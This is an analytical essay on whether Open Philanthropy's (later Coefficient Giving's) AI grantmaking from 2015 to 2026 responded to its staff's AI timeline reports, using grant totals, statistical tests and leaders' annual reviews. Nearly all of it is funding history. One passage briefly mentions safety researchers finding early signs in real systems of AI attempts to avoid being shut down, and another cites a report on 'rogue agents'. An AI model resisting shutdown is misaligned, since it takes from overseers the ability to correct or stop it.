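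The $14.5 million for alignment projects may be another sign of new interest. In 2021 the organisation created several programmes that invited applications for funding. Karnofsky and Berger hoped these would turn up good opportunities that staff would otherwise have missed. If the alignment projects came from an open call, many of the recipients were probably new. MIT, however, had probably received an earlier grant for the same work, since its grant's title ends in "(2022)", like that of Redwood's renewal.

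The smaller grants more often went to new grantees. Epoch received $2.0 million in June 2022 and about $7 million in April 2023. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make advanced AI systems follow human intentions, received $265,000 in March 2022 and $1.25 million in November. AI Safety Hub received $235,000 for startup costs. These grants fit the idea that Open Philanthropy was looking for more people to fund in 2022, but they added little to the yearly total.

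### AI's share of all giving

Open Philanthropy's giving to all causes also grew quickly in these years. It recommended over $200 million in grants in 2020, according to Karnofsky, and over $400 million in 2021, according to Karnofsky and Berger. In 2022 it recommended over $650 million, which Coefficient Giving describes as far more than in any previous year. AI grants could therefore have risen simply because the organisation had more to give.

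| Year | All causes, $ million | AI grants, $ million | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over 200 | up to 30 | at most 15% |
| 2021 | over 400 | 72 | at most 18% |
| 2022 | over 650 | 72 | at most 11% |

The actual shares may be lower because the published totals are minimums. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives a long-run figure of about 12%.

The 2021 share may be well below 18%. That year Open Philanthropy announced $300 million for charities recommended by GiveWell and gave $50 million to launch its criminal justice programme as a separate organisation. Adding the $72 million for AI brings the sum to $422 million, before any money for farm animals, biosecurity or scientific research. Either the true total was far above $400 million, or the $400 million figure left out the part of the GiveWell money that Open Philanthropy hadn't yet granted.

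AI's share of Open Philanthropy's giving probably fell in 2022, when total giving rose by more than half and AI grants stayed level. The share should have grown if the reports had persuaded Open Philanthropy to rank AI higher among its causes. Moving the CHAI, CSET and MIT grants to match the annual reviews makes the fall start earlier, with maximum shares of 25%, 16% and 9%.

Some spending that may have been a response to the reports is not labelled as AI. Including all $72.5 million of the separate capacity-building programme raises the 2022 share to at most 22%. There is no comparable figure for 2021, so the share including that programme may have risen or fallen.

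### Could the rise be chance?

A simple test asks how unusual the totals for 2021 to 2024 are. These are the four years after the first timeline report. There are 210 ways to choose four years out of ten:

10! / (4! × 6!) = 210

If the reports had no effect and spending had no trend, the four years after the report would be no more likely than any other four to have high totals. The test ranks all 210 ways to choose four of the ten years by the gap between average spending in those four years and in the other six.

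With 2024 at the bottom of its range, $51 million, the top of the ranking is:

| Rank | Years chosen | Average of chosen years, $ million | Average of other years, $ million | Gap, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2019, 2021, 2022, 2024 | 63.7 | 21.8 | 41.9 |
| 2 | 2019, 2021, 2022, 2023 | 62.4 | 22.7 | 39.8 |
| 3 | 2021, 2022, 2023, 2024 | 60.4 | 24.0 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 2017, 2019, 2021, 2022 | 60.0 | 24.3 | 35.7 |

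The real split has the third-largest gap of the 210 choices, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 1.4% of the time. If Open Philanthropy granted more than $59 million in 2024, which is likely, the real split ranks second and the figure is about 1%. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 5%, which here means ranking in the top ten.

This is weaker evidence for an effect than it looks, because the test assumes that spending had no trend, and AI spending was rising before 2020. Suppose that the total had grown by exactly $9 million every year, about the rate that *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* found for 2015 to 2021. The last four years would then have the highest totals, and the real split would rank first of 210, even though growth did not change when the reports came out.

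Other starting dates also rank high on the test. There are again 210 ways to choose six years out of ten, and the split between 2015–2018 and 2019–2024 ranks second among them, at least as high as the split at 2021. From the totals alone, a reader could therefore date the change to the start of 2019, more than a year before the first long report.

The problem is worse in the series that spreads each grant over its duration. Its totals for 2021 to 2024 are all higher than any total before 2021, so the real split ranks first. But a five-year grant raises five neighbouring totals at once, so the ten totals are not independent evidence. In a smooth series that rises gently, the real split will almost always rank near the top.

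A fairer comparison is with the earlier trend. A straight line fitted to the award-year totals for 2015 to 2020 rises by about $7 million a year. Extending the line predicts an average of $59 million a year for 2021 to 2024. The actual average was between $60 million and $76 million, depending on the 2024 total. At the bottom of that range, the trend from before the timeline report accounts for the whole increase. At the top, spending was $17 million a year above the trend.

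An increase of that size would be hard to tell from the normal swings in the totals. With one-in-twenty odds of a false alarm, the average for 2021 to 2024 would have to exceed the trend by:

t × s × √(1/4 + 1/6 + 5²/17.5) = 2.13 × 19.3 × 1.36 ≈ $56 million a year

Here s is the typical distance of the 2015–2020 totals from the line fitted to them, in millions of dollars, and t is the standard multiplier for a line fitted to six points. The fractions under the square root allow for the four years in the later average, the six years used to fit the line, and the uncertainty of extending the line five years beyond its middle. The last fraction is by far the largest.

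To stand out from the trend, spending would therefore have had to average about $115 million a year, nearly twice the amount the trend implied. That is $460 million over the four years, compared with an actual total of $242 million to $306 million. A moderate response to the reports, such as an extra $15 million a year, would be too small to detect in these totals.

The result would be much the same if the missing money, estimated at $27.6 million for 2020, belonged to 2021 instead. The earlier trend would be flatter, and spending in 2021 to 2024 would exceed it by $32 million to $48 million a year. But the 2015–2020 totals would also be more scattered around their trend line, so the increase needed to stand out from that scatter would grow to about $72 million a year.

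## What did the organisation say set its pace of spending?

In their yearly reviews from 2016 to 2025, Open Philanthropy's leaders gave several reasons for not spending more: limited senior staff time, unsettled views on how to divide money between causes, a shortage of strong grants and a fall in the donors' assets. They ranked AI highly as a cause partly because of what they expected from the technology, but in these reviews they never attributed a change in the AI budget to any of the long forecast reports.

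| Review of | AI grants reported | Plan | Limit on spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | One grant of $1.2 million | Make AI a major priority for staff time, with no set amount of money | Time of managers and senior staff |
| 2016 | About $11 million | Keep total giving level | Unsettled views on dividing money |
| 2017 | About $40 million | Keep total giving level, perhaps for several years | Unsettled views on dividing money, and few long-term projects ready to fund |
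| 2018 | No total | Avoid major growth in total giving | Unsettled views on dividing money |
| 2019 | No total | Keep total giving level | Research on dividing money still under way |
| 2020 | No total | Give over $200 million to all causes | None given for AI |
| 2021 | No total | Double total giving in 2022 and triple it by 2025 | Number of staff |
| 2022 | No total | Give over $700 million to all causes and reconsider how to divide it | Supply of good grants, then falling assets |
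| 2023 | No total | Roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over a few years | Number of staff and supply of good grants |
| 2024 | About $50 million for technical safety | Give at least $40 million for technical safety within months | Senior hiring and doubts about earlier grants |

### Staff time comes first

In 2016 Open Philanthropy committed mainly staff time to AI. In April, in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky assigned Daniel Dewey to the cause full-time and promised a large part of his own time and Beckstead's. He expected this to slow the organisation's work on choosing causes. He set goals of at least $10 million each for biosecurity, criminal justice and farm animals, but set no such goal for AI and warned that "we won't necessarily recommend a large amount of grantmaking".

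In his May 2016 case for AI as a cause, Karnofsky said that senior staff time was scarcer than money. The organisation had roughly doubled its staff in 2015, and the managers who might have looked for AI grants were also training new colleagues. His forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years therefore affected how staff spent their time before it could affect the budget.

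The first year's AI grants were small given how much attention the organisation's leaders gave the cause. Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that AI received about $11 million, half of it to start CHAI, compared with about $21 million for biosecurity, $20 million for criminal justice and $15 million for farm animals.

Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* that the total rose to about $40 million in 2017. Without the $30 million for OpenAI, it would have been slightly below the 2016 figure.

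These figures are more accurate than the early-year estimates of $6 million for 2016 and $36 million for 2017. Together with the $1.2 million grant from 2015, they leave only about $3 million of the spending known by March 2019, excluding CSET, for 2018 and the first weeks of 2019. The four-year total hardly changes.

The date of the CSET grant matters more. The database dates it to January 2019, but Karnofsky counted it as the largest AI recommendation of 2018 in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*. Counting the $55 million in 2018 would lower the upward trend in AI grants before the first long reports from about $7 million a year to about $4 million. Spending in 2021 to 2024 would then exceed the trend by $16 million to $32 million a year, which is still well within the normal variation.

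### Keeping giving level

Karnofsky deliberately limited growth in giving after 2016. Total giving through the organisation's own programmes had risen from under $20 million in 2015 to over $100 million, and he thought it could "fairly easily" rise further. But he was not confident enough about where the money should go, and wanted to settle some basic questions first, including how much to give to people alive now, to animals and to preventing global catastrophes.

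A year later, Karnofsky expected that the organisation might not try to increase its giving much for several more years. He also said that, for causes like AI, one reason was that work aimed at the distant future was "generally less shovel-ready" than work with quicker results, meaning that fewer projects could use a large grant straight away.

Karnofsky reported that during 2018 Open Philanthropy decided to lean towards saving for long-term causes over larger budgets for causes with quick results. So it was already holding back money that it expected to spend largely on long-term causes before Cotra or Carlsmith had published a report on AI.

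Saving can make sense even for a funder that regarded twenty years as an urgent deadline, if good projects are scarce now and the funder can create more of them by building up a field. But the disadvantage of saving grows as the expected date of transformative AI gets closer, and the annual reviews of these years contain no estimate of it.

### Dividing the money

In January 2018 Open Philanthropy published an update on how it would divide its capital. Its leaders didn't want to rank every grant on a single scale of good done per dollar, because a few very uncertain judgements would then determine the result.

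The update used chickens to illustrate the problem. Suppose a donor thinks there is an even chance that a chicken's welfare matters 1% as much as a person's and an even chance that it doesn't matter at all. On average, a chicken counts for 0.5% of a person, so a grant that helps 300,000 chickens is worth as much as one that helps 1,500 people. Animal charities can help chickens so cheaply that they would receive nearly all the money, even though the donor thinks there is an even chance that chickens don't matter.

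Future generations create the same difficulty on a larger scale. The update's author thought there was a more than 10% chance that he would eventually value preventing extinction at least a trillion times more highly than a simple count of lives saved today would suggest. At that value, almost any grant to reduce the risk of extinction would beat almost any other grant.

Open Philanthropy planned to avoid this by dividing its capital into "buckets", each for a different worldview, by which it meant a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour one kind of giving. In a "long-termist" worldview, a grant's value depends on its effect on the long-term future of civilisation, while in a "near-termist" one it depends on benefits within roughly the next fifty years. Each bucket would have its own standard for deciding whether to make a grant or save the money. The organisation expected to recommend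 at least half of all capital for long-termist buckets, which would pay for most work on AI. It expected to recommend about 10% for straightforward charity such as GiveWell's recommendations.

The size of each bucket would depend partly on how plausible staff found each worldview. The update suggested that interested staff might each enter their own estimates of the main inputs, discuss their differences and then look at the medians. Tuna and Moskovitz would make the final decision.

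### The worldview investigations programme

A year after that update, Karnofsky announced a programme tentatively called "worldview investigations". Staff would identify debatable beliefs that strongly influenced the choice of causes, study the arguments on both sides, and publish resources that let outsiders criticise the organisation's reasoning. His example was the belief that there was "a nontrivial likelihood" of transformative AI by 2036, the end of the twenty-year period in his 2016 forecast. The programme was therefore to test a belief that the organisation had already acted on.

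Karnofsky wrote that the work would have a major benefit if it changed the organisation's mind or the minds of people who disagreed. Beckstead led the work at first, and new research analysts were to make it a priority. The goal was to write up one or two important beliefs fairly thoroughly by 2020, though the write-ups might not be ready for the public.

The research took longer than planned. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky explained that each question drew on several academic fields without belonging to any of them. Analysts had to learn a lot of unfamiliar research without expecting to become experts, and then keep deciding which parts to study closely. People who could do this were hard to find, and the programme had added only one new analyst, Davidson. The closest thing to a finished investigation was still a report on which animals deserve moral concern.

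In the same review, Karnofsky wrote that the organisation had to divide its capital between long-termist and near-termist giving, choose among long-termist causes, and choose among near-termist causes. He called the worldview investigations "crucial" for the first two decisions but less important for the third. The staff would finish the three AI drafts in 2020 while the organisation kept giving at its current level of over $200 million a year across all causes.

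A simplified version of the whole scheme is:

AI grants in a year = capital × long-termist share × fraction of that share spent in the year × AI's part of the spending

Suppose a funder has $10 billion, sets aside half for long-termist work, spends 2% of that half each year and gives half of that spending to AI. It would grant $50 million a year for AI. If a forecast led it to raise the long-termist share to 60%, AI grants would rise to $60 million. If the forecast instead led it to spend 4% a year, they would rise to $100 million.

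The amounts are invented, but the example helps explain why good forecasts could have had little effect on the yearly totals. Karnofsky wrote that the investigations would inform the long-termist share and the choice of long-termist causes. He didn't give them a similar role in setting the fraction spent each year, although an early date for transformative AI should matter most in that part of the formula.

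Open Philanthropy built a model of how fast to spend, but only for near-termist causes. Karnofsky described it in his review of 2020. Peter Favaloro and Saarthak Gupta simulated many possible futures, varying the returns on investments, how quickly other donors increased their giving, and how quickly good opportunities disappeared as the world improved. Their results informed a decision to give $100 million to GiveWell's top charities. Karnofsky's review describes no equivalent model for long-termist causes, so it doesn't show how Cotra's median date would translate into a yearly budget for AI.

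After finishing the main timeline reports, the research team moved on to other questions, including what kinds of risk transformative AI might pose and what that meant for current priorities. The team was also updating its estimates of the value of a year of healthy life and the wider benefits of economic growth, which mattered for near-termist giving.

### Growth resumes

The organisation ended its policy of giving about the same amount each year soon after the first AI reports came out. It gave over $400 million in 2021, and in May 2022 Karnofsky and Berger announced that they aimed to roughly double that amount in 2022 and triple it by 2025. They planned to hire more than 30 people in 2022 and more than 100 over four years to handle the larger budget.

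Karnofsky and Berger listed Davidson's and Carlsmith's reports as published work, separately from the spending targets, and gave no budget for AI. They didn't say that finishing the research let the organisation grow, though the timing fits that explanation. Karnofsky had said for years that the organisation needed clearer views before it gave much more, and it now had them in writing. But most of the growth in 2021 went to global health. Support for GiveWell's recommendations rose by $200 million, about as much as total giving did.

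In 2022 a falling stock market reduced the available assets, and the organisation gave over $650 million instead of its target of about $800 million. It cut its planned support for GiveWell's recommendations from $500 million to $350 million. Berger dropped the targets for 2024 and 2025 in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*.

He also gave the most direct account of what had limited AI spending earlier, writing that long-termist spending had historically depended mostly on "the size and number of opportunities for productive grantmaking". Through 2022, about 30% of all the organisation's funding had gone to long-termist areas. In 2018 it had expected to set aside at least half of its capital for them, but a funder can reserve half its money for a cause and still spend only a third of each year's budget on it while the field is small.

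Berger said spending grew in 2022 because the long-termist fields had matured over the previous few years and could now absorb more money. A forecast report could have contributed indirectly by persuading researchers to enter the field and apply for grants, but Berger didn't say so. He mentioned Davidson's takeoff model only in a list of research that staff had published.

### The decision to double

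While money was plentiful and good long-termist projects were scarce, the organisation could put off choosing between causes, because a larger AI budget took little from the others. When its assets fell, it had to choose, since each extra dollar for AI meant a dollar less for malaria nets or some other cause. In late 2022 the staff began work on a recommendation to Tuna and Moskovitz about how to divide the money between global health and catastrophic risks.

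In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) wrote that Open Philanthropy would aim to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years if it could find enough good grants, and gave three reasons.

Available assets had fallen by about half during 2022 and then recovered half of the loss, which left them about 25% below their peak. The organisation responded by requiring every grant to do more good per dollar. Berger expected this to affect global health more than catastrophic risks, because many global health grants had only just met the old standard. Grants for catastrophic risks varied more, and the best far exceeded that standard.

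The collapse of FTX in November 2022 removed another large funder of work on AI and pandemics. Open Philanthropy had predicted that the FTX Future Fund would eventually grant tens of billions of dollars, so the collapse more than halved its estimate of total future funding for reducing catastrophic risks. Its staff usually assume that the value of funding rises with the logarithm of the total, as Cotton-Barratt assumed for research effort, so halving the expected total doubles the value of the next dollar.

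Advances in AI also contributed. Berger wrote that some of his colleagues had expected breakthroughs like those of the previous two years and were less surprised. The rapid advances had made transformative outcomes seem more likely to him, and avoiding bad ones seem more important.

Of all these public statements, this one comes closest to saying that a changed expectation about AI had changed how the organisation divided its money. Berger attributed the change to progress in AI itself. He had been co-chief executive since June 2021 and could read every report his colleagues wrote. If those reports had already persuaded him, the new systems should have changed his mind less. But before 2023 he was responsible for global health and Karnofsky oversaw the long-termist grants, so Berger's doubts needn't have held back the AI budget then.

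The decision didn't raise spending at once. Early in 2023 the organisation lifted a pause on new commitments for catastrophic risks, and Berger wrote that it was expanding its staff more than its spending that year. The pause and the hiring help explain why AI grants fell to $46 million in the year of Davidson's takeoff report.

Berger thought the organisation had hired too slowly. Between 2019 and 2022, grants for catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold while the number of programme staff working on them only doubled, so each was handling about three and a half times as much money. The team was too small to pursue all the opportunities that appeared when public interest in AI grew.

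The sevenfold increase depends on how Berger counted the CSET grant. If he had counted its $55 million in 2019, AI grants alone would have come to $59 million that year, and a sevenfold increase would have brought them to $413 million. But the 2022 total was about $650 million, including $350 million for GiveWell's recommendations, which left only about $300 million for everything else. He probably counted the grant in 2018, as Karnofsky had, or counted the money as it was paid.

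The pace of spending still depended on the supply of good grants. Berger estimated that the number of fundable projects above the organisation's standard had been growing by about 50% a year, though early evidence suggested that the growth was slowing. He hadn't decided whether to accept weaker grants or move the money to another cause if the growth stopped.

### Berger's judgement on 2024

By March 2025 Berger thought the organisation had been too cautious. It had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety in 2024, a rate he called "too slow". He thought it should have expanded this work earlier and was "now playing catchup".

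One reason was that qualified senior people were hard to hire. The organisation had searched outside for a leader with long experience in technical AI safety but did not find one. Favaloro, who had worked on the near-termist spending model, took over the programme in late 2024. Staff recognised early that AI information security, which includes protecting AI models from theft, was important, but for several years none of them was clearly responsible for it.

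The other reason was disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. Berger thought the staff had been slow to notice that better AI systems were making such research more useful. Researchers had once worked on predicted dangers in systems that didn't yet exist. By 2024 they could look in real systems for early signs of some of those dangers, such as attempts to avoid being shut down, and test ways to prevent them.

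This mistake was only partly about timelines. Cotton-Barratt's formula has separate terms for the probability of early arrival and the usefulness of current research. A funder could fully accept Cotra's dates and still underestimate how much more researchers can learn once capable systems exist, an increase that none of the timeline reports was designed to measure.

Cotra herself ran technical safety grants before Favaloro. In 2024 she moved to tracking AI capabilities and planning for the possibility of transformative AI within the next few years. Her 2022 revision had given the earliest dates of any staff forecast, so an expectation that AI would arrive late probably doesn't explain the low spending on technical safety. A strong belief in early arrival apparently wasn't enough to raise spending without more senior staff and grants that looked worthwhile.

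Berger made his judgement in hindsight, and he added that it remained to be seen how the expansion would turn out. A year earlier, he had said that if none of a funder's grants look poor after its budget falls, it wasn't spending aggressively enough before. The organisation's new call for proposals on technical safety aimed to give at least $40 million over a few months, nearly as much as it had committed to such work in all of 2024.

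### Checking the priority or enlarging it

Open Philanthropy may have used the reports to check a priority it had already chosen. It made AI a major priority in 2016. From January 2018 it expected at least half of all its capital to go to long-termist work, and later that year it decided to save money for that work. Staff had recommended the grant for CSET before the investigations began. The programme's example date, 2036, also came from the earlier forecast.

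Alternatively, the reports may have kept the priority in place or enlarged it. Karnofsky held total giving level for years while questions about causes remained open, and he called the investigations crucial for deciding how to divide the capital. Giving grew quickly once the main reports were finished. If the AI reports had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 well below 1%, it would have been difficult to keep reserving so much money for long-termist work.

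The best evidence that the findings enlarged the AI programme is that some of the people who held them were also responsible for the grants, so they didn't have to convince a separate budget committee. Karnofsky oversaw the long-termist grants from June 2021. That year he also published a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. He and Berger said the series incorporated much of the organisation's research. Cotra, who wrote the main timeline report, later managed the technical safety grants.

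Yet the dated decisions favour the first interpretation of the choice of AI as a cause, and they give little support to the claim that the reports set the size of the AI budget. Whenever the leaders explained why they weren't spending more on long-termist work, they cited a lack of staff or good projects, or unsettled views on how to divide money. When they decided to double spending on catastrophic risks, they cited assets, FTX and progress in AI.

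It is easier to defend the more modest claim that the reports may have given the leaders enough confidence to keep long-termist money in reserve, build up the field and hire for it, so that the organisation could spend more when opportunities appeared. Spending would then rise several years after the research, with no jump at publication. This effect is difficult to test, because growth in the supply of good projects would produce the same pattern.

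### Decisions that the public can't see

The annual reviews contain little about the AI budget. After the 2017 review, the leaders stopped giving a total for AI, and the next figure, for 2024, covers only technical safety. A budget can also differ from the total granted. If staff were allowed to spend $100 million on AI in 2021 but found only $72 million of good grants, a forecast could have raised the budget without changing that total.

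Staff discussed many of the relevant questions in private. In 2017 they finished an internal review of the AI programme's impact and lessons, and Karnofsky wrote only that the organisation might publish a summary later. Another internal process led to the 2023 decision to double spending on catastrophic risks. Berger published its conclusions and main reasons, but not the estimates that staff entered or the options they rejected.

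Karnofsky (2016), in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, explained that the organisation had also designed its process to give major weight to the views of leaders and programme officers, including in decisions about single grants. A programme officer who had read Cotra's draft might have approved a grant that they would otherwise have refused, and no one would need to mention the draft in an annual review.

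Tuna and Moskovitz had the final say on spending. Berger wrote in 2024 that they had become more involved, so their views would now affect some decisions that staff would until recently have made alone. He expected them to keep deferring to staff in most cases. There is nothing in the reviews about whether either of them had read the forecast reports or changed their mind because of one.

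## Is the rise since 2025 a late response to the reports?

Coefficient Giving's leaders have explained the rise since 2025 mainly by what AI systems can already do and by the money they expect from new donors. The forecast reports may have made the leaders more ready to respond, but there is little evidence that the reports directly caused the rise.

The organisation's AI commitments doubled in 2025 and were on track to roughly triple in 2026, two to six years after the reports came out. A delay that long is possible because hiring staff and building research groups take years.

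### How the grantmaking changed

In Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter, Berger dated the change to early 2025. The technical AI safety team had concluded that the field no longer lacked useful lines of research. Better AI systems had made experiments more informative, and the main limits were now money and skilled people.

The team responded with a public request for proposals. *A Call for AI Safety Research* described the research areas the team wanted to fund, suggested projects and explained the dangers the work might address. The team also changed its approval process to make these grants faster. It made more than 200 technical safety grants that year, averaging less than $800,000 each.

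In spring 2026, two staff members, George Rosenfeld and Ryan Fugate, led a project to speed up grantmaking more widely. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, according to Coefficient Giving's September post. Staff approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, 12 days after first speaking to him. He is founding an institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety. The institute aims to hire 10 to 30 people by January and 30 to 100 by September 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*.

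Grants also became much larger. The $160 million grant to Resolution was the organisation's biggest AI safety grant so far. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates the nonprofit's founding to June 2026 and the grant's announcement to the second week of July. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, had been chief scientist at the British government's AI Security Institute. Resolution also recruited researchers from the institute and from Timaeus, an alignment research group.

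According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution will receive $108 million as a base, and the other $52 million depends on its success in hiring and its need for computing power. The full grant would be slightly larger than everything Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety in 2025.

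The $68 million for Epoch is a renewal worth more than double its previous four years of support. Coefficient Giving made most of its global catastrophic risk grants above $20 million in 2026. Staff also encouraged strong grantees to ask for more, including money for computing power and for salaries competitive with those at AI companies. Some of the rise therefore pays for more expensive research rather than more projects.

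In September the organisation launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* describes talent scouts, pitch days and a reward for anyone who refers a successful founder. Founders can receive up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, or more if the team has a strong record.

The organisation had grown from just over 100 staff to nearly 150 during 2024, and Berger planned to hire about 70 more in 2026. Even so, according to the September post, staff time is the main limit on the AI and biosecurity teams. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an essay by a Coefficient Giving staff member, makes a similar argument about the whole field. Dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but very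 few advisers can find and check projects for them.

### The reasons given in 2026

Berger wrote in his March letter that people who expected AGI soon had predicted much more accurately than he had. He had spent most of his career at the organisation on global health, and at first he doubted that work on AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. For several years he had half expected progress to slow, but it continued each year.

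He supported this with measurements of AI progress. Epoch's index of AI capabilities showed no sign of slowing. The length of software tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, as estimated by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, seemed to be growing at an increasing rate. Models were also doing large parts of some engineering projects, and had reached scores on standard tests sooner than most expert forecasters predicted. Berger acknowledged that expecting a trend to continue because it has continued so far is also how financial bubbles form.

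Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient Giving's president, almost certainly wrote the September post. Its author had begun leading the grantmaking on AI safety and biosecurity 18 months earlier, and Berger announced in March 2025 that Oehlsen was taking over AI that month, after taking on biosecurity in mid-2024. Her staff page, Coefficient Giving's *Emily Oehlsen*, confirms that she leads both. The post probably dates from the first nine days of September 2026, because it includes a total for August and announces the launch of Project Tailwind that same day, and staff last changed the main page of Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) on 9 September.

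Oehlsen wrote that many experts now expected transformative AI sooner than before, perhaps within the next few years. She also expected it sooner, mainly because of rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of "agentic coding" (AI systems that write and test software largely on their own), AI companies' unprecedented revenue growth, and her daily use of AI. She was uncertain about these projections and thought most of the grants would be worth making even if transformative AI took much longer.

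Her other reason was a possible wave of new donors. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, as Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. If the new donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give about $37 billion annually. Berger told Smith that he had almost no idea how much of this money would come through Coefficient Giving.

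Oehlsen argued that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive now will help them use larger sums later. Expected donations are also a reason to spend early, even if AI is far away. The staff usually assume that returns to spending are logarithmic, which means each dollar will do less good once the new money arrives, so a funder who expects that money should spend more of its own before then.

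The organisation's global health grants suggest that expected donations affected spending. According to EA Funds, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, citing expected growth in future funding, and called the increase a one-off surge. An early date for transformative AI isn't an obvious reason to spend more on malaria, so expected donations probably account for part of the AI increase as well.

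These donations still depend on progress in AI. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raises the concern that much of the new money for independent scrutiny of AI companies will come from shares in those same companies. If those shares lost value, the budget for checking the companies' systems would fall too.

Tuna and Moskovitz already had more money than they could easily give away. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion, with about $10 billion more in Good Ventures. In the same article, Tuna said that competition was pushing companies to develop AI as fast as possible, and that society and its institutions might struggle to keep up. By March 2026, Berger described Good Ventures as eager to give faster. A year earlier, he had called it an open question whether to advise faster giving.

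### Testing for a delayed effect

If the reports caused the rise after a delay of several years, we would expect the people approving grants to refer to them. We would also expect the reports' authors to have had some control over budgets, or at least close contact with the people who did, and the new grants to follow from the reports' findings.

The public explanations for the rise contain few references to the forecast reports. In March 2025, Berger quoted a 2016 forecast by Karnofsky and called it "very prescient in hindsight". In his 2026 passage on AI progress, he linked to a post by Cotra on X, but not to her report or Davidson's. Oehlsen credited colleagues who had worked on AI and biosecurity for many years, including Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, but didn't mention the reports.

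The lack of citations to the reports in leaders' writing for donors and applicants is weak evidence against an effect, because leaders seldom cite old research there. Staff may have cited the reports in their notes on individual grants or when choosing topics for the request for proposals. Those citations would show that the reports helped staff choose projects, but not that they increased the budget.

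Technical safety commitments more than tripled in 2025, the first full year after Cotra stopped managing them. If her forecasts had been the main influence on the budget, the sharpest rise should have come while she was in charge. However, a shortage of senior staff may have hidden the forecasts' influence, and her successor may have carried out plans she had started.

Cotra then turned to planning for the early arrival of transformative AI, and early in 2025 Open Philanthropy set a goal of responding quickly if it came soon. Zabel now leads this work. Cotra's influence on the goal is plausible, but Berger didn't credit it to any particular report or person.

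Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith all left in 2025, before commitments passed $1 billion a year. Berger, Oehlsen and Favaloro, who oversaw the expansion, had all previously worked on the global health side. Berger attributes his own change of mind to watching AI improve, though all three could have read the reports and been slow to accept them.

Berger also said that this kind of research is hard to use in grantmaking. He gave the example of a good theoretical paper on how AI systems could do safety work, which he thought was still far from a plan for what to fund. He said that rebuilding an internal AI research team to help close that gap was a possible priority for 2026.

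His remark helps explain why a report might take years to affect grants. But the organisation still saw the gap as a problem three years after Davidson's takeoff report, which suggests that it had made only limited use of such research. The main findings are unlikely to have determined the size of the 2025 budget if nobody had turned them into a funding plan.

Some of the new grants match the reports' findings. Epoch studies AI progress, the same subject as Cotra's and Davidson's reports. Davidson's three-year estimate for takeoff also supports preparing early. Resolution plans to use AI to speed up alignment theory research, which fits a model in which AI gradually takes over AI research.

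Resolution's founders gave a different reason for its timing, arguing that the best AI systems had only recently become able to make real progress on theoretical problems. A match between grants and the reports' findings is also weak evidence of a late response. The reports mostly estimated when AI would arrive and how fast it would improve, so almost any safety grant made in a hurry would fit them.

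### Comparing it with a response to AI progress

The other explanation is that staff spent more because they saw AI improving quickly. The table shows how the evidence fits each explanation.

| Evidence | Late response to the reports | Response to AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders explained the rise by recent AI systems | Does not fit well | Fits |
| Technical safety grants tripled after Cotra stopped managing them | Does not fit well | Fits |
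| Expectations for 2026 rose sharply between March and September | Does not fit | Fits |
| Oehlsen thought AI might arrive within a few years | Partly fits | Fits |
| AI's share of all giving rose in 2025 | Fits | Fits |
| Staff began planning for early arrival | Fits | Fits |
| Redwood, first funded in 2021, received much larger grants | Fits | Fits |

Between March and September 2026, the organisation went from doubting that AI giving would rise dramatically to expecting it to triple. The reports were three to six years old by then and had not changed. During those months, staff approved grants faster and found more large projects to support, and new donors may have come to seem more likely.

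The expected dates also differ. Cotra's median was about 2050, later revised to about 2040, while Oehlsen was considering arrival within a few years. In Cook and Corlouer's model, moving the median from 2050 to 2040 raises the best rate of spending by a fifth, while moving it on to 2030 more than doubles the rate. If their model is roughly right, the published medians would have justified a much smaller increase than a median close to 2030. But Cotra's revision did give a 15% chance of arrival by 2030, so a reader who focused on that possibility could have acted sooner.

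Total giving rose by more than half in 2025, to just over $1 billion, while AI commitments doubled. This raised AI's share from about a quarter to about a third, after it had probably fallen in 2022. The organisation was giving AI a higher priority, but the larger share does not indicate whether the forecasts or the AI systems themselves were the reason.

Redwood is the best example of a possible delayed effect of the reports. Its first grant came in late 2021, after most of the reports had appeared, and its largest grants came in 2025 and 2026. If the reports influenced the first grant, they also contributed indirectly to the later ones.

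However, early grants can also lead to a rise in grants years later without any report. In 2019, more than a year before Cotra released her draft, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to the summer programme that became MATS. The first MATS class had five fellows. The programme now runs several classes a year of around 100 people, and it reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time on AI safety and security. Some of the researchers Open Philanthropy can now fund are therefore available because of a grant it made before the long reports came out.

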